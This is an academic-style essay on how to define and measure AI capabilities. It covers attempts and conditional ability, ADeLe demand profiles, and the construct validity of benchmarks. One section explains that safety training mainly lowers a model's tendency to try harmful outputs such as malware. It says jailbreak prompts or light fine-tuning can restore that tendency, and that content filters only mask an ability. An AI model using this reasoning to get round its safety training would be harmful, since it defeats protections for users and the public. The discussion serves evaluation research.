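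Discarding outputs has a drawback that is visible in real data. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models on whether their answers were correct and whether they stayed the same across two wordings of a question. The questions involved chains of "front" and "behind" relations. With chains of four, GPT-4.1 was right 98.3% of the time and gave matching answers to 97.5% of the pairs. With chains of 1,024, it was right 73.1% of the time, gave matching answers to 67.3% of the pairs, and got both versions right in 56.8% of them.

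An evaluator who treated every mismatch as a non-attempt would discard nearly a third of the long-chain pairs, raising GPT-4.1's success rate from 73% to about 84% (56.8 divided by 67.3). That seems too generous, because a person who loses track of a long chain and gives inconsistent answers is still trying to follow it. The behavioural test is good at spotting a model that is copying or guessing on instruction, but it can misclassify unreliable reasoning as a lack of trying. Harding and Sharadin don't claim that the test is the only way to identify attempts, and evaluators probably need a better one for hard tasks.

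### Safety training and propensity

The idea of trying is most useful for explaining what safety training does. Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and their preferences guide further training. Afterwards, the model produces hate speech much less often. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often the model tries to produce hate speech, and leaves how often it succeeds when it tries roughly unchanged. They point out that the training changes the model little compared with the training before it, that a little more fine-tuning easily undoes it, and that "jailbreak" prompts get around it.

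If we ignore coincidental successes, the rate at which a model does something is the probability that it tries multiplied by the probability that it succeeds when it tries. A model that attempts to write malware in response to 2% of requests and succeeds on 90% of its attempts produces working malware for 1.8% of requests. So does a model that attempts it every time and succeeds on 1.8% of its attempts. If a jailbreak makes both models try every time without changing their success rates per attempt, the first model's rate rises to 90% and the second's stays at 1.8%.

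The same split helps explain why different prompting methods work. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, while chain of thought makes it more likely to succeed at a task it is already attempting. A content filter changes neither the model's probability of attempting a task nor its probability of succeeding. If the filter blocks every harmful output, the product lacks the deployment-specific ability, but the model behind it keeps the general one. Philosophers call this masking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a crystal glass stuffed with packing material. The glass is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if struck.

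How often a model tries to do something is an example of a propensity, a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) explains that more capability never makes success less likely, but too much or too little of a propensity can. Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is the best. A model might be able to calculate these averages and still choose the first option because it is too averse to risk, or the third because it is reckless.

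Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a range of suitable propensity, with success less likely above or below it. They pushed models from six families towards or away from traits such as risk aversion, and found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. Capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either alone. A regulator who wants to know what a model *will* do needs both measurements, but one who worries about determined misuse should give much more weight to capability, because the misuser will try to change the propensity.

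### Comparing models fairly

Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models by testing each under the conditions in which it does best, so long as it is really attempting the task there. They argue that giving two models the same test under the same conditions can be unfair, because those conditions can hold back one model more than the other.

Some evidence supports their worry. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) tested Qwen and DeepSeek models on mathematics problems with the same cap on output length. The Qwen models produced a usable answer in 88.4% of runs and the DeepSeek models in 97.7%. A comparison of accuracy under that cap would partly measure how much each model writes before it answers. The study compared particular setups, so the gap may not hold for the two families in general. Comparisons with people can also be uneven. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes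 that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while models get neither.

The case for identical conditions is also strong. HELM, a large evaluation project from 2022, varied some settings between models but kept its prompts the same, even though its designers knew that other prompts would give better results and might change the rankings. They regarded prompts as part of the user's behaviour and didn't want to rely on "model-specific incantations". Most users won't spend long looking for the ideal wording. Tailored conditions also let the evaluator's effort affect the result. If a company tries 500 prompts on its own model and five on a competitor's, its model may score higher because of the extra prompts.

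Harding and Sharadin reply that what a user can do with a model is separate from what the model can do. That seems right, so the conditions should depend on the purpose of the comparison. The bookkeeper has one prompt and one scanner, so she should test both models with those. A safety team that wants to know which model could do more harm in skilled hands should look for the best conditions for each. It should also put the same effort into each search and report how much, which would remove the easiest way to cheat.

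### Could it try?

Philosophers have argued for decades against the idea that "can" means "would if one tried". One counterexample, from J. L. Austin, is a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried, yet she surely had the ability. This example does little damage to Harding and Sharadin's version, which requires only that attempts succeed reliably and so allows for an occasional miss.

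Keith Lehrer gave a more serious counterexample, in which a man has a pathological aversion to red candies, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would succeed, since his hands work. But he can't bring himself to make that choice, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one.

A perfectly safety-trained model would be in the same position. Suppose no prompt could get it to try to write hate speech. It might still be true that it would succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin accept this is a problem, although they are unsure whether "if it tried, it would succeed" is definitely true or false of such a model.

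They suggest a repair from other philosophers, who say that someone can do a thing if some action is practically available to them and they would do the thing if they tried that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't explain what makes an action available, so the repair is incomplete as a theory of ability. Harding and Sharadin answer this objection for language models by measuring how available an action is by the total probability of the outputs that would count as doing it.

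This turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree, and someone still has to choose a cut-off. Language models usually give at least a tiny probability to every possible string of text, unless the sampling procedure rules some out. An action with a one-in-a-million chance per prompt would probably not appear in a laboratory test of 1,000 prompts, but it would happen about 1,000 times over a billion requests.

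A related problem arises with systems that never try. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. None of its outputs is an attempt at addition, so none is a failed attempt. If the definition requires only that there be no failed attempts, UNIFORM counts as able to add. Harding and Sharadin obviously don't want that result, and an evaluator who heeded their warning about narrow ranges of attempts would not reach it. But the definition itself should probably require the model to try on a good share of the items.

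### Behaviour with more than one explanation

The behavioural test can show that a model isn't doing the task without showing what it is doing instead. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests models on questions with information removed that a person would need to answer them. A model that still answers correctly might remember the item or be using a superficial cue that remains, such as a negative word. To separate these explanations, the researchers wrote new items that no model could have memorised. All eight language models they tested showed the same shortcut pattern on these items, so memory can't have been the only explanation.

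New items worked there because the two explanations predicted different behaviour. Harding and Sharadin admit that their test can't separate explanations that predict the same behaviour under all conditions. For example, no change to the input can separate "real understanding" from a very good sensitivity to which words occur together if the difference never shows in the output. Researchers may then have to look inside the model and intervene on how it represents the input. In other cases, researchers can't run the test. In translation, for example, almost any change to the text changes the correct answer, so there may be no irrelevant change to make.

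A deeper difficulty is that the evaluator must decide in advance which changes are relevant. Yan and colleagues replaced digits with arbitrary symbols and expected a model that understood addition to still add correctly. The mathematician would agree that the choice of symbols is irrelevant to addition. The bookkeeper could say that the test should not include this change because her invoices never contain such symbols. Harding and Sharadin agree with her when the claim is about a particular use, since they allow only changes that the model could meet in that use. For a claim about addition in general, the evaluator has to know what "addition" covers before testing. The conditional analysis therefore makes the question of what the claim means more precise, but does not answer it.

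### When a failed search shows inability

Successful attempts under one set of conditions are enough to show that a model can do a task. Showing that it can't is much harder, because the definition requires that no suitable conditions exist, and nobody can try every prompt.

A failed search can still be good evidence that a system lacks an ability, depending on what the evaluators tried and whether their methods would have worked if the system had the ability. Trying three prompts in an afternoon shows very little, but a search that used many prompts and some fine-tuning would be far more convincing, especially if the same methods had brought out the ability in similar models. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they accept that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence about the original. They suggest that the amount of computing needed might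 measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

Sometimes we can prove that a system can't do a task. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) shows that if a system can't tell two inputs apart, and no single response is right for both, it must get at least one wrong. Suppose the firm's scanner blurs every 3 and 8 into the same shape. No prompt will enable a model to read both digits correctly from the scan alone. But a system that can tell two inputs apart may still answer both incorrectly.

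This argument covers fewer cases than it might seem to. A model that receives "strawberry" as three tokens doesn't receive its letters individually, but it would normally receive a misspelling as different tokens. It can therefore distinguish the two spellings and could in principle have learned how many letters each contains, so its counting mistakes don't prove that it can't count letters.

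## The view that a capability is a level on a general scale

Supporters of the first two views ask whether a system can do a given task. Supporters of the third think it is more useful to ask how much of an ability the system has. They hold that a system has some level of logical reasoning, for example, and that each task requires some level of it. Comparing the two levels should then predict whether the system will succeed at tasks it hasn't been tested on.

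*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a high jumper. If we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will clear 1.8 metres and fail at three. If we know only that she cleared 85% of her past jumps, we can predict very little, because that figure depends on how high the bar was. She could reach 100% by attempting only low bars.

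GPT-6.1 Sol's arithmetic score has the same weakness, because a test with more very long sums would have lowered it. The length at which errors begin would not have changed, and it is more useful to someone whose sums differ in length from those in the test.

Supporters of this view first need a way to measure how difficult a task is, because difficulty is much less obvious for most tasks than for arithmetic, where anyone can count the digits.

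### How ADeLe measures an ability

The most developed method is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. A demand level is how much of a given ability a test item requires, on a fixed scale. An ability profile is a system's estimated levels on several such scales. The method has five steps:

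1. Write a rubric for each of 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. The last two cover how unusual an item is and how long it would take a person. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three example items per level.
2. Rate every test item on every scale. GPT-4o did this for 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings.
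3. Run a system on the items and mark its answers.
4. For each scale, find the share of items that the system gets right at each demand level, and fit an S-shaped success curve to the results.
5. Take the system's ability to be the level at which the curve passes 50%.

A test item can be demanding on one scale and trivial on another. In the Sally–Anne test, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this item may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

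Step 4 is difficult because most items make several demands at once. If a model fails a question that needs level 3 reasoning and level 5 chemistry, the failure is poor evidence about its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep only the items at each level of a scale on which no other demand is higher. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of the natural sciences, that left 3,785 items. The model got 62% of them right, and its ability was 4.3. Repeating each of the 699 level 5 items 500 times would have lowered the average to below 40%, but the ability would still have been 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same.

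A model with an ability of 4.3 solves about half the items at level 4.3, not everything up to that level. The bookkeeper needs a 97% success rate. On a standard logistic curve, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)), where *a* is the ability and *d* the demand, so this model reaches 97% only when the demand is about 0.8 or lower. Real curves can be steeper or flatter, so she would need the curve as well as the ability. A claim that places a system at a level on a scale still needs to say how often the system must succeed.

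### From a profile to a prediction

Zhou and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same paper, give a small example with four abilities.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The prediction is that the system will fail, because its second ability is two levels below what the item demands. The comparison also offers an explanation of the failure and suggests that, for the system to succeed, either its second ability would have to rise or the item would have to demand less of it.

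Profiles can explain results that seem to conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both benchmarks were presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues put the model's quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning at 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K item demands levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, while the hard OlymMATH items demand around 4 and sometimes 5. The model also scored slightly lower on GPQA (59.1%) than on the easy version of OlymMATH (61.8%). GPQA demands less reasoning but more knowledge of the natural and applied sciences.

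Someone might say that the model can reason mathematically after seeing only the first score, but deny it after seeing only the second. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, concludes that AI systems can reason "but only up to a point", and that point differs between models.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. It received an item's 18 demand levels and its "unguessability" (the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing or following obvious cues), but not the text of the question.

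They judged the predictor by its AUROC and its calibration. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to a randomly chosen item that it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. A predictor is well calibrated if its stated chances match how often the model succeeds, so that the model succeeds on about 70% of the items given a 70% chance. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated chances and the actual success rates.

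On new items from familiar tasks, the average AUROC was 0.84 and the calibration error was 0.01. When Zhou and colleagues held back whole tasks from training, AUROC fell to 0.81 and calibration error rose to 0.02. When they held back whole benchmarks, AUROC was 0.75 and calibration error was 0.04. They also fine-tuned a language model to predict success from the text of each question. It did about as well on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on unseen tasks and much further on unseen benchmarks. A benchmark average can't distinguish between items, so its AUROC is 0.5.

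These results are good evidence that demand levels capture something general about what makes items hard, but they are a weaker guide to individual items. On unseen benchmarks, the closest of the three tests to a firm's new task, the AUROC is 0.75. This means that, given one item the model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Microsoft's summary reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o, but this figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not a measure of accuracy.

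All 15 models date from the generation of OpenAI's o1 (late 2024 and early 2025) or earlier. The best of them still got many level 5 items right, and the battery has very few good items above that level. Their ability estimates above 5 are therefore extrapolated, partly by assuming that success falls to zero by level 20. Most of the battery would presumably be easy for a leading model of late 2026, so its profile would depend even more on extrapolation until someone adds harder items.

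### Matching systems to jobs

Prunty and colleagues applied the approach to newer models and to work. They tested six systems from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano, on 19,535 items rated for their demands. All six were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. The two Gemini 3 models stood out mainly for planning and combining information.

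Prunty and colleagues also surveyed employees in six occupational domains, from warehouse work to customer service, and kept 410 responses after quality checks. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they imagined building a "robot helper", picked the five abilities it would need most and divided 100 points among them. The researchers used these points as weights to average each system's abilities, which gave the system a suitability score for each activity.

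Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash second. The order hardly changed between activities because employees gave most of their points to the same few abilities, such as planning, memory and language, whatever the activity. A firm choosing between systems would therefore learn little from the scores beyond which system is strongest overall. The scores might help more in deciding which activities to try first. For one company with 35 respondents, communicating and researching looked the most promising.

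Prunty and colleagues say the scores can't replace a pilot. The main reason is that employees rated how *important* each ability was, not how much of it the work demands. If the bookkeeper gave 30 of her 100 points to reading numbers, that would show how much reading matters compared with other abilities, but not whether her faded invoices demand level 2 or level 4. The suitability score is therefore useful for comparison, but it isn't a probability of success.

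A pilot could also reveal problems that the survey missed. People don't notice much of their own thinking, and an AI system may do a job differently from a person. The researchers tested models mostly on text, without the tools and external memory that a working product might have. They compare their scores to an aptitude test, which can help an employer shortlist candidates but doesn't replace a probationary period.

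### Abilities inferred from many models' scores

ADeLe fixes its scales before testing any system. Researchers can instead collect many systems' results and infer the abilities from patterns in them.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, does this for individual items. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, uses the logistic formula given above, but it estimates the abilities and the difficulties together from a table of who got what right. An item is hard if few of the systems that tried it succeeded. Nobody needs to write a rubric, but the difficulty of an item depends on which systems took the test. A new item has no difficulty until some system has attempted it, so the basic method can't predict success on it. (Some extensions avoid this by estimating difficulty from an item's features, much as ADeLe does.)

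Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. The results can depend heavily on which models they include. Zhou and colleagues compare two studies of language models carried out a few months apart. In one, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In the other, Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor.

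*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* finds that what looks like a general ability in benchmark scores mostly reflects model size. Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so their scores on different benchmarks rise together, and factor analysis produces a dominant factor. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores, allowing for measurement error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, it fitted the data better relative to its complexity than ordinary factor analysis did. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than a method that extends scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size.

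Fixed scales make it easier to follow progress over several years. A new model doesn't change the estimates for old ones, so a regulator's threshold would keep its meaning. The profiles also show differences that a single factor would hide. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason at length, even small ones, did better at logic, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds.

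But the estimates depend on the test more than the high-jump comparison suggests. Suppose most items that demand level 3 reasoning also demand level 3 chemistry. The filter in step 4 keeps these items because neither demand is higher than the other, so a model that knows little chemistry will appear to reason badly. According to the paper's supplement, the filtering makes estimates depend on how demands are correlated in the battery. Adding more level 5 copies of the same items would not change a model's estimated ability, but it might change if the items were replaced with ones that demand little besides the ability being measured.

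### Choosing the dimensions

Someone has to decide which abilities get a scale. Zhou and colleagues adapted their list from earlier work that drew on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. They treat two abilities as distinct if people can think of many tasks that demand a lot of one but not the other, even if the two usually occur together.

This rule leaves a lot of room for choice. The preprint says that "working memory" is not a very insightful concept for AI systems, but Prunty and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, put it on their list of 18. They also merged abilities whose demands tended to occur in the same items, which left eight. Zhou and colleagues would keep such abilities separate if they were conceptually distinct.

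One reply is that prediction can show which list is better. Zhou and colleagues gave the same kind of predictor different information about each item. The table shows the AUROC for each version.

| Information about each item | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demand levels and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful of those 19 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
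| One rating of overall difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The poor results for Bloom's taxonomy show that not every list works. But six figures predict almost as well as 19, so the results don't single out these 18 abilities as the right ones. The third row is even harder to reconcile with the view. GPT-4o produced that rating when asked only how difficult each question was, and on unseen benchmarks this one number gives about four-fifths of the full profile's improvement over a coin toss.

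Zhou and colleagues could reasonably reply that a single difficulty rating doesn't explain why a model fails, so a firm can't use it to decide whether its model needs better access to facts or better reasoning. They also warn against keeping only the scales that predict best today, because the most useful scales differ between families of models. Logical reasoning ranked second in usefulness for the Llama models but outside the top ten for the distilled DeepSeek models. Researchers who had chosen scales by their usefulness before reasoning models appeared might have dropped the scales on which those models improved.

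This is a good argument for keeping a broad list, but it doesn't show that a scale called "metacognition" measures what psychologists or ordinary speakers mean by that word. Two scales with different names could predict equally well, but the names would still matter to a regulator reading the profile.

### A language model rating the demands

Using GPT-4o to rate the items looks circular, especially because it was also one of the 15 models tested. It might rate an item as easy because it can answer it correctly, and its successes were the easiest to predict of the 15 models.

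Zhou and colleagues checked for this by having DeepSeek-V3 rate the items instead. GPT-4o was still the most predictable model, with an AUROC of 0.876, down from 0.882, and the overall results barely changed. Rating its own test therefore can't be the main reason for GPT-4o's predictability. A much smaller Llama model produced somewhat worse predictions, averaging 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on unseen benchmarks.

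They also compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of five people on 900 items. The average agreement was 0.86 on an index where researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. The people agreed with one another slightly less, at 0.83, before they discussed their differences. But all five helped write the paper, so we don't know how well outsiders would agree with them.

Prunty and colleagues add that a model applying a rubric has a different role from a model taking a test, and that human experts supply the standards in the rubric. But their results show that models don't always apply a rubric reliably. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed so much about two abilities (attention and self-restraint, and remembering to do something later) that the researchers dropped both. For the 16 abilities they kept, the correlation between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

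The charge of circularity is therefore weak against ADeLe's predictions, which can be tested against later successes and failures. It is stronger against the labels, because if a rubric mixes up two abilities, a model that follows it faithfully will produce labels that mix them up too.

### Can one ability make up for another?

The prediction of failure in the four-ability example assumed that strength in the third ability couldn't make up for weakness in the second. Strength in one ability can sometimes make up for weakness in another, as when someone who can't see a friend's face in the dark recognises her voice. In other cases, the weakest ability limits what a person can do. Prunty and colleagues give the example of a person with excellent spatial reasoning who still can't drive without learning to work the controls.

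The choice of rule can reverse a prediction. The logistic formula gives chances of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88% for the four abilities taken separately. The table shows four ways to combine them.

| Rule | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average, so strengths offset weaknesses | 67% |
| Geometric mean, which penalises weaknesses more | 52% |
| Weakest ability alone | 12% |
| All four must suffice, each independently of the others | 7% |

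Only the last two rules clearly predict failure. Zhou and colleagues tried formulas of this kind on real results, using all 18 abilities and unguessability. The ordinary average had an AUROC of 0.741, the geometric mean had 0.738, and a rule intermediate between these two formulas had 0.757. These gaps are small, and different tasks may well need different rules.

Supporters can reply that nobody has to choose a rule in advance, because the random forest learns from data how demands combine, and it predicts better than any of the formulas. But using it gives up some of the simplicity of comparing two profiles by eye. Comparing by eye can also mislead. The DeepSeek model's reasoning abilities were all slightly above 4, so someone who compared them one at a time with demands of 4 would expect it to solve more than half of the hard OlymMATH problems, but it solved 13.3%. Some of the problems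 demanded more than 4, but several narrow margins can also add up to a low chance of success.

The rule matters less if the aim is only to rank systems. Prunty and colleagues used a geometric mean for their suitability scores and then tried a wide range of alternatives. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first on 17 of the 18 activities throughout. They also tested their method for estimating abilities on 20 simulated systems with known profiles. The shapes of the estimated profiles correlated at 0.92 with the true shapes. But the simulated systems followed the combination rule that the method assumed, so this test can't show that real systems follow it.

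### Do the levels have a unit?

The high jumper's ability is measured in metres. Zhou and colleagues want their levels to work similarly, with a true zero and meaningful ratios, so that an item at level 4 is twice as demanding as one at level 2.

Critics argue that "twice" has no clear meaning on such scales. Two level 2 puzzles don't make a level 4 puzzle in the way that two one-metre poles placed end to end make two metres. Zhou and colleagues themselves accept something close to this when they say that putting ten simple additions into one question makes it harder to get entirely right but doesn't raise its demand for quantitative reasoning.

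More generally, the critics argue that we can stretch a scale of ability without changing what we observe. Zhou and colleagues spaced their levels so that, very roughly, one person in 10 could answer a level 2 item and one in 1,000 could answer a level 4 item. By that measure, the level 4 item is 100 times as demanding, although the level numbers themselves give a ratio of 2. Prunty and colleagues use similar levels but treat each additional level as multiplying difficulty by *e* (about 2.7), which makes the level 4 item about 7.4 times as demanding. If we stretch abilities and demands together and adjust the success curve to match, all three versions make the same predictions, so we can't tell from test results alone which ratio is right.

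One reply is to interpret the numbers through odds of success. On the standard logistic curve, a system whose ability is one level higher has about 2.7 times the odds of success on the same item. Evaluators can check that claim, but it gives meaning only to differences between levels, not to ratios of them. It also holds only if success rates follow that curve.

Another is to tie the levels to something outside the test. ADeLe's scale for how long an item takes already does this, using the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. The other scales could use the share of people who can answer an item. For now, that share comes from a rule of thumb, which Zhou and colleagues based on figures for educational attainment and extended to every scale. Careful testing with people could replace it with measured shares.

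The most convincing reply is that many uses don't need a unit. To predict success, the bookkeeper needs to know how far a system's ability is above or below her task's demand on the same scale, and how the success rate changes with that distance. She doesn't need to know whether one system reasons twice as well as another. A regulator could likewise require extra safeguards for any system above level 4 on some scale.

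Comparing levels across scales is riskier. Zhou and colleagues intend level 4 in logical reasoning and level 4 in social understanding to be equally demanding, because the same share of people should be able to meet each. Prunty and colleagues make no such assumption about their levels. Until someone measures what share of people can meet each level, a profile with a 5 for reasoning and a 3 for social understanding doesn't establish that the system is better at reasoning than at understanding people.

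## The view that a capability word is defined by its relations to others

A regulator who reads that a system is at level 4 for "reasoning" still has to decide whether that scale measures reasoning. Supporters of the fourth view think a capability term gets its meaning from its relations to particular tasks and to other capability terms. On this view, "reasoning" partly means an ability that helps with syllogisms and number sequences, tends to go with a good working memory, and has little to do with noticing other people's emotions. A test measures reasoning if its scores fit that pattern. A "reasoning" test consisting only of spelling questions probably wouldn't fit it, because its scores would correlate more with vocabulary than with skill at syllogisms.

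Psychologists developed this idea for tests of people. They use the word "construct" for a quality, such as anxiety or intelligence, that nobody can observe directly. They have argued since the 1950s about what gives a test construct validity.

### Two ways for a test to go wrong

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test covers too little of what its name implies, and construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something else also affects the scores. The second can lower or raise scores. A chemistry exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of chemistry warrants, while a sight-reading exam overestimates a musician who has already practised the piece.

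One test can have both faults. GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, which its designers described as useful for probing informal reasoning. It covers too little to test reasoning in general, because it contains only arithmetic word problems. A model that reasons well can also fail it by misreading a question or miscalculating. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) considers GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but calls for more clarity when people extend the result to logical reasoning.

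What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick's example is skill at communicating mathematical ideas, which might well be a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge. But the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics included this skill in a broader construct called "mathematical power", and a test of that construct should reward it. Evaluators therefore have to decide what the capability term covers before they can look for either fault.

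### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often designers of language-model benchmarks deal with these problems. They searched 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts then read the articles and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

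| Practice | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defining what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presenting evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Comparing the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Using complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned something whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". In 12.3% of cases, the designers took all their items from whatever datasets were easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% they took some of them that way. Relying on such datasets can leave gaps that are easy to miss. For example, people take the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles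 problems with larger numbers.

The 53.4% figure is probably too high, because the reviewers' examples of evidence include authors suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. The judgements were also difficult, and when two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. These percentages are therefore approximate, but it seems clear that many designers name an ability without doing much to show they have measured it.

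### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists disagree about what such a demonstration would require. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed the network account, which holds that to say what anxiety is, a scientist has to state the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws connect anxiety to other constructs, and others connect it to things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws a nomological network (from the Greek word for law). The laws can be statistical, but at least some must involve observations, so that evidence can count against them.

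Suppose students' scores on a new test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Researchers then find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with the students' career aims, so ambition looks like a poor explanation. Cronbach and Meehl would be fairly confident that the test measured anxiety, provided that the current theory of anxiety explained these correlations and didn't predict any that were missing.

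The network also offers an answer to Bridgman, who thought that, strictly speaking, two measuring procedures give two concepts. Physicists have to use different procedures to measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, but they call both "temperature" because their theory connects both procedures to one quantity.

Messick and Michael Kane developed the inferential account, on which validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score, not to the test itself. Messick counted the social consequences of using the score as part of validity. Kane asked evaluators to write out the argument from the score to the conclusion and find evidence for each assumption. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this method to ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into categories. A score supports a conclusion about new photographs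 from the same source if the test photographs are a large random sample and the model hasn't trained on them. To conclude that the field is making progress on image classification in general, researchers also need evidence that the results extend to other collections and that ImageNet's version of the task fairly represents the general one. Without that evidence, they should narrow the conclusion.

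Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this causal account, a mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because heat makes mercury expand. They think the other accounts put too much weight on meaning and correlation, and too little on what exists and what it causes.

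The accounts can disagree about the same test. A reasoning benchmark's scores might correlate with everything they should, even though nobody has found anything inside the models that could count as a reasoning ability. A supporter of the network account could accept the benchmark. Borsboom and colleagues would say its validity is still unproven, and Kane would first want to know what someone planned to conclude from the scores.

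### The case for the network account

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the network account is the best available for language models. He thinks the causal account demands too much. It isn't clear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but have only fragmentary results for broader abilities.

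A supporter of the causal account could accept this and conclude that we should stop saying models reason. Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, because capability terms help people describe and predict what models do. The causal account has also proved difficult to apply to people. Borsboom later conceded that he had mostly failed to find believable causal explanations of how broad traits such as general intelligence produce test answers. These problems show that evaluators can't yet use the causal account for a word like "reasoning", though it may still be right about what validity is.

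Freiesleben objects that the inferential account gives little help with saying what reasoning is. An evaluator who wants to list the assumptions behind "this model can reason" must already know what that conclusion means. Kane accepted that theoretical constructs typically need a network. The two accounts therefore fit together quite well. An evaluator can use the network to say what "reasoning" means and Kane's method to check a particular use of the score.

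Borsboom and colleagues also doubted that relations alone could define many psychological terms. Freiesleben replies that networks in psychology are sparse because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas researchers can easily give one model many more tests. This only partly answers the doubt, because a network in which reasoning correlates with working memory, but not with emotional intelligence, might fit skill with numbers just as well. More correlations would rule out some alternatives, but the choice of tasks is probably the main thing that distinguishes "reasoning" from similar capabilities.

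### Four steps for "reasoning"

Freiesleben defines the network before writing any test questions. For reasoning, he starts with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human cognitive abilities. The theory has three layers, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a single general factor at the top. The tasks below reasoning include continuing sequences, judging syllogisms and planning several moves ahead. Freiesleben's simplified version adds the expectations that reasoning rises and falls with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence.

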